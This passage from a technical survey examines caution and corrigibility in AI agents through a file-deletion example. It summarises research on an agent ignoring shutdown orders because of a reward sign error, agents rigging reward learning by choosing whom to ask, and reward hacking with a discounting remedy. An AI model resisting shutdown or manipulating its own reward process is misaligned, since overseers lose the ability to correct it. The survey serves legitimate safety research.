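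*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error could cause such a failure. An agent can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, and the agent can learn from her orders. But 10% of the time, a sign error makes the agent think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better whatever she says, so the agent ignores an order to shut down. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she can gain at most. No amount of evidence would correct the agent, because the true reward function isn't among those it considers.

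If designers force the agent to obey the shutdown order, the person can secure an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the situation in which the order takes effect if it can. Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified part of the system rather than on the whole model of the reward being right.

Others look for a kind of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) that doesn't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to modify a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Nayebi, whose ranking of aims appeared earlier, proves that maximizing a single reward function can't meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class.

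### Answers that the agent can steer

Asking can also go wrong when the agent has some control over the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is the easier way to earn reward. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable.

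The experiment implements this in a small grid where the agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives the banker and doctor goals a weight of one half each. It is compared with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, which is treated as the correct goal.

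| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently, at even odds | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
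| Both give the same answer, at even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it still walks over to ask her because the banker's reward counts in full only after she has said so. The trip wastes 0.4 under either goal. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because the answer would make the money worthless.

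When we calculate the value of information, we assume that an answer reveals a fact that was already true. In these two cases, the answer creates the goal instead. The same could happen with the project folder. If a colleague calls everything clutter, her opinion is no evidence about what the owner wants, and a Bayesian agent would ignore it. An agent that adopts A whenever somebody says "clutter" would go straight to her, delete the files and credit itself with 10. The probability of A is still 0.6, so the expected value of deleting them is −2.

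A learning process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. But an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and before the toss the agent can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins. The two possible rewards remain equally likely, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose. The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change.

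The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. If designers tell an agent to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If they instead specify the reward that somebody would have written if the agent had never been turned on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The comparison agent in the grid works this way.

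For this to work, designers have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, which makes it hard to protect against both rigging and missing hypotheses. If designers fix the learning process before anyone thinks of the lawsuit, the owner can't add it later, but letting her add it may give the agent a reason to influence what she adds.

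## How caution becomes a lasting mistake

Archiving the project folder is a sensible hedge when A and B are about equally likely. An agent can keep archiving long after this stops making sense, because its decision rule doesn't depend on the odds, because it never tries anything else, or because its designers wrongly treated the cautious option as harmless.

### Rules that ignore the odds

When the probability of A is 0.99, deleting the files has an expected value of 9.7 and archiving them has an expected value of 5.99. A maximin agent still archives, because it compares only the worst payoffs, −20 and 5. Over 100 such folders, its expected total is 371 lower than if it deleted the files. Suppose the agent could ask one question, with a penalty of 3, and get a perfect answer that settled all 100 folders. Asking it would raise the expected total by 396.

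A maximin agent would give up some reward to get a perfect answer, but most evidence doesn't rule out either hypothesis. If the owner is right 99% of the time and says "clutter", the probability of B falls to about 1 in 9,800. But B is still possible, so an agent that reapplies maximin after her answer archives the files anyway. It could avoid this by committing beforehand to act on her answer, but that has the drawbacks described earlier.

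Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Their own agent is less extreme. It lists its hypotheses from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds β, then plans for the worst hypothesis on the list. If β is 0.95, the agent drops B from the list once the probability of A exceeds 0.95, and deletes the files.

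### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose an agent handles a series of folders, and either A is true of all of them or B is. If it deletes a folder that people need, they complain, so one deletion reveals which hypothesis is true. It learns nothing from archiving a folder. When the probability of A is 0.8, deleting is worth 4 and archiving 5.8. An agent that considers one folder at a time archives the first one, still gives A a probability of 0.8, and so archives every later folder too.

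An agent that plans ahead does better. Deleting the first folder scores 1.8 less on average than archiving it, but afterwards the agent knows what to do and can expect 9.6 per folder. With only two folders, the expected total is already 13.6, compared with 11.6 for archiving both. However, the first deletion has a one in five chance of destroying files that people need. If that loss were 20 million instead of 20, no realistic number of folders would justify the experiment.

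Even a perfect Bayesian that plans ahead can get stuck. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealized agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Pick any routine, and imagine a "hell" environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but pays 0 forever once it departs from it. Now choose a small number ε and give the agent these starting probabilities:

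- 1/(1 + ε) for the hell environment
- ε/(1 + ε) for its ordinary mixture of environments

Departing from the routine is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the routine as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. While it follows the routine, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their probabilities. With ε at 0.1, the agent gives the hell environment a probability of 91% forever, even if departing would earn the maximum reward at every step.

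Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They constructed it to make the agent fail, so the theorem doesn't show how often such failures happen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that in a bandit problem, such a prior can keep the agent choosing any given option with an expected reward above zero. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), added exploration such as Thompson sampling can reduce the problem. In the folder example, an agent that explores this way would sometimes delete a folder and learn from the result.

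Trained agents can make a milder version of this mistake. In a simulated maze from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent could reach its goal by a short path or a longer one that met the safety limit. A risk-neutral agent took the short path. A risk-averse agent took neither, apparently because it overestimated how unsafe the long path was and explored too little to correct the estimate. An agent that was optimistic while exploring found the long path.

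Some situations offer no safe way to learn. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can abstain, for a payoff of 0, or act, which has a payoff of at most 1 and may cause a disastrous loss. Abstaining reveals nothing about what would have happened if the agent had acted. They prove that if every situation is sufficiently unlike the ones the agent knows, no method can guarantee that its average regret will shrink towards zero. An agent that always abstains misses a payoff of 1 every time if acting is fine, but if acting is disastrous, a single attempt can lose as much as all those missed payoffs combined.

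To keep caution from becoming a lasting mistake, Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors. It hands over control if, under those hypotheses, the mentor would beat the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability of handing over falls to zero. With β close enough to 1, the agent will also probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event in a broad class. The proofs require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the general method takes too much computation to run.

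### Defaults that do harm

Liaw and Plaut's agent can always abstain safely, but real defaults often have consequences. If hypotheses A and B have different best actions, whatever the agent does, including nothing, falls short of the best action under at least one of them. Setting the payoff for doing nothing to zero under every hypothesis doesn't change these shortfalls.

Suppose the disk will fill up tonight unless the agent deletes the project folder, and archiving the files frees no space. A full disk makes a backup fail, which lowers the payoff by *c* under either hypothesis. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.6, deleting has the higher expected payoff when *c* is above 7.6. A maximin agent archives unless *c* is above 25. If the designers left the deadline out of the payoffs, the agent archives however large *c* is.

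When the default can be disastrous too, caution may offer no guidance. Liaw and Plaut describe a choice between two actions, one with unlimited gains and the other with unlimited losses. An agent that can't tell which is which can only guess.

### Learning which action is cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could work out for itself which action was safe. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in a task of identifying handwritten digits. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The agent was then shown images of clothing and letters, which were not in its training data.

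The k-of-N method repeatedly draws *N* reward functions, finds the *k* under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on those. A 1-of-20 policy is very cautious, while a 10-of-10 policy plans for the average. When the method planned for each image separately, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. A policy based on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. When the method planned for all the images together, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 29% of the clothing images and 6% of the letters.

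In another version, a wrong answer lost points. Asking for help earned a little when a signal showed that help was available, but was the worst possible action when it wasn't. On clothing images, the cautious policies often asked when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and made lower-stakes guesses instead.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and added some noise to the rewards. With 1% of the digit images, the cautious policies were no more likely than the others to ask for help with unfamiliar images, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help reliably brings a reward. Caution was strongest with 10% of the data and weaker with all of it. The table gives results for new images of familiar digits, with separate planning for each image.

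| Training data used | Asks for help (1-of-20) | Correct (1-of-20) | Correct (10-of-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 87.0% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 96.6% | 99.4% |

Most of these requests for help were unnecessary, since planning for the average nearly always gave the right answer. The 1-of-20 policy earned about 0.08 fewer points per image than the 10-of-10 policy with 1% or 10% of the data, and about 0.02 fewer with all of it. The smaller data sets also got more training passes, so the amount of data may not explain the whole pattern.

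In a driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road during testing. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not define rewards for any of the unfamiliar situations, so these tests show that the policies acted cautiously but not whether the benefits of caution outweighed its drawbacks.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

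Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's estimated value when the evidence about it conflicts. The agent picks the action with the highest

μ / (1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h))

where μ is the average estimate from several value models, σ_m is the standard deviation of their estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of people's ratings. The weights λ, α and β control how much the disagreement matters.

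In a 10-by-10 grid, the goal gave a reward of 10, and each of three traps that the agent was supposed to avoid gave a reward of 4 per visit. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average, and the discounting agent visited them 274.0 times, which is 93.6% fewer. Mean reward was 165.87 for the ordinary agent and 1.23 for the discounting agent.

Most of that lost reward was false reward from the traps, so it isn't a loss on the real task. But 1.23 is still low, because an agent that reached the goal in every episode, with 2.74 trap visits along the way, should have scored at least 13 after the small penalty for each step. If the figures are on the same scale, the discounting agent usually failed to reach the goal.

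In a smaller grid, Singha also reports the true reward, which the agents never saw. Discounting raised it from −19.8 to −4.0, while the reward the agent observed averaged 9.1. The last two averages differ by 13.1, but Singha gives the average gap as 3.2, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The simulated raters were programmed to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement showed the agent where the harm was. Singha warns that the method may suppress useful exploration in fields such as scientific discovery.

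Dividing by uncertainty also makes an uncertain harm look better than a certain one of the same average size, because dividing an action's negative estimated value moves it closer to zero.

### Caution that weakens as evidence grows

One remedy is a rule that gives less weight to bad hypotheses as they become less likely. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 on A and gets independent answers that are each right 80% of the time, and every answer is "clutter". The rules differ in how many of these answers they require before the agent deletes the files.

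| Rule | Deletes when the probability of A is above | "Clutter" answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 0.862 | 2 |
| Worst hypothesis on a list covering 95% (Cohen and Hutter) | 0.95 | 2 |
| Average over the worst 10% of cases | 0.986 | 3 |
| 1-of-20 | 0.993 | 4 |
| Expected reward divided by one plus its standard deviation (Singha) | 0.9995 | 6 |
| Maximin | Never | No number is enough |

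The row for Singha uses the settings from the experiments, λ = 2 and α = 0.5, and assumes that people's ratings agree.

Basing caution on an agent's own probabilities is risky because the agent can become confident for bad reasons. In the lawsuit example, the agent became certain of A although A was false, and this kind of caution would have disappeared at the same moment. This approach also doesn't help an agent that archives every folder and learns nothing from it, because that agent's probabilities never change.

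*SHAPO* (2026) describes the opposite schedule, in which an agent starts with little pessimism and becomes more pessimistic with experience. Strong pessimism would suppress exploration early on, but later it guards against dangers the agent has learned to estimate. This order makes sense in a simulator, where early mistakes do little harm, but it would be a poor choice for an agent whose first mistake could delete the only copy of someone's file.

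### Expiry dates

The agent could also archive the files for 90 days and delete them if nobody has asked for them by then. This is wise only if silence is strong enough evidence for A. If there is a 90% chance that someone would have asked under B, silence raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.94, and deleting is the better choice. If that chance is only 50%, silence raises the probability of A to 0.75, and the files should stay in the archive. The two choices are equally good when the chance that someone would have asked under B is 76%.

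People may need tax records only once a year, so 90 days without hearing from anyone is little evidence that the records can be deleted. It is therefore safer to make a new decision at the expiry date than to delete them automatically.

Rules that agents write for themselves may need expiry dates too. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared agents that kept their memory across machine-learning tasks with agents that started each task afresh. Memory helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but it didn't consistently improve the final results. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 missed a deadline and wrote itself a rule to secure a safe solution first. Its work then got worse on both later tasks. This was a single run, and competition for the computer's resources may have contributed.

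### Scheduled questions

Designers can make an agent check its assumptions from time to time, even when its own calculations give no reason to. Checking at a fixed interval is wasteful if the owner's wishes never change. If those wishes can change, the agent should check less often over time but never stop.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, work out a schedule for handing control to mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also considers rewards as low as −L possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward drops to −1 or below, and also at random times. At step *t*, the chance that a random handover begins is t^(−1/3), and each one lasts

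ln(*t*) / (6(1 − γ))

steps, where γ is the discount factor. They prove that, with this schedule, the agent comes to match or outdo the best mentor at almost every step.

The handovers become rare very slowly. With γ at 0.99, the chance that one begins is 1% per step after a million steps, but each lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, a mentor is in control about 26% of the time. These numbers come from a schedule chosen to make a proof work, and a practical schedule could give the mentor control much less often.

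Mentors also limit what the agent can discover. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions remain unavailable to it. If L is large enough and every mentor always archives old files, the agent will never be the first to delete any.

### Reversible trials

A trial can provide the missing evidence with a smaller loss. Suppose the agent deletes the folder but keeps a backup for a month. Under B, someone notices and restores the files, and the trouble reduces the payoff from 8 to 6. The worst result is then 6, which is better than the 5 that archiving guarantees, so even a maximin agent should run the trial.

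This depends on people noticing in time. If nobody does, the backup expires and the payoff under B is −20. If A has a probability of 0.8, a trial has a higher expected payoff than archiving when the chance of someone noticing is above 35%. A maximin agent would choose the trial only if that chance were above 96%.

Liaw and Plaut's agent can't undo its actions, so it limits its trials to situations close to the ones it knows. It divides this trusted region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful. The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of the number of decisions the agent will face, or 6.9 for a thousand decisions and 13.8 for a million. The agent never acts outside the region, however well its trials near the edge turn out. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future versions could expand the region around cells where acting has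 gone well.

In the experiments in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent with too little optimism failed to enlarge the set of situations it could handle safely, while one with too much kept exploring instead of earning reward. A moderate level worked best, but the choice mattered less the longer the agent ran.

A successful trial can also mislead the agent about other folders. If it tries deletion only on folders that look like clutter, it learns little about the rest from a month without complaints.
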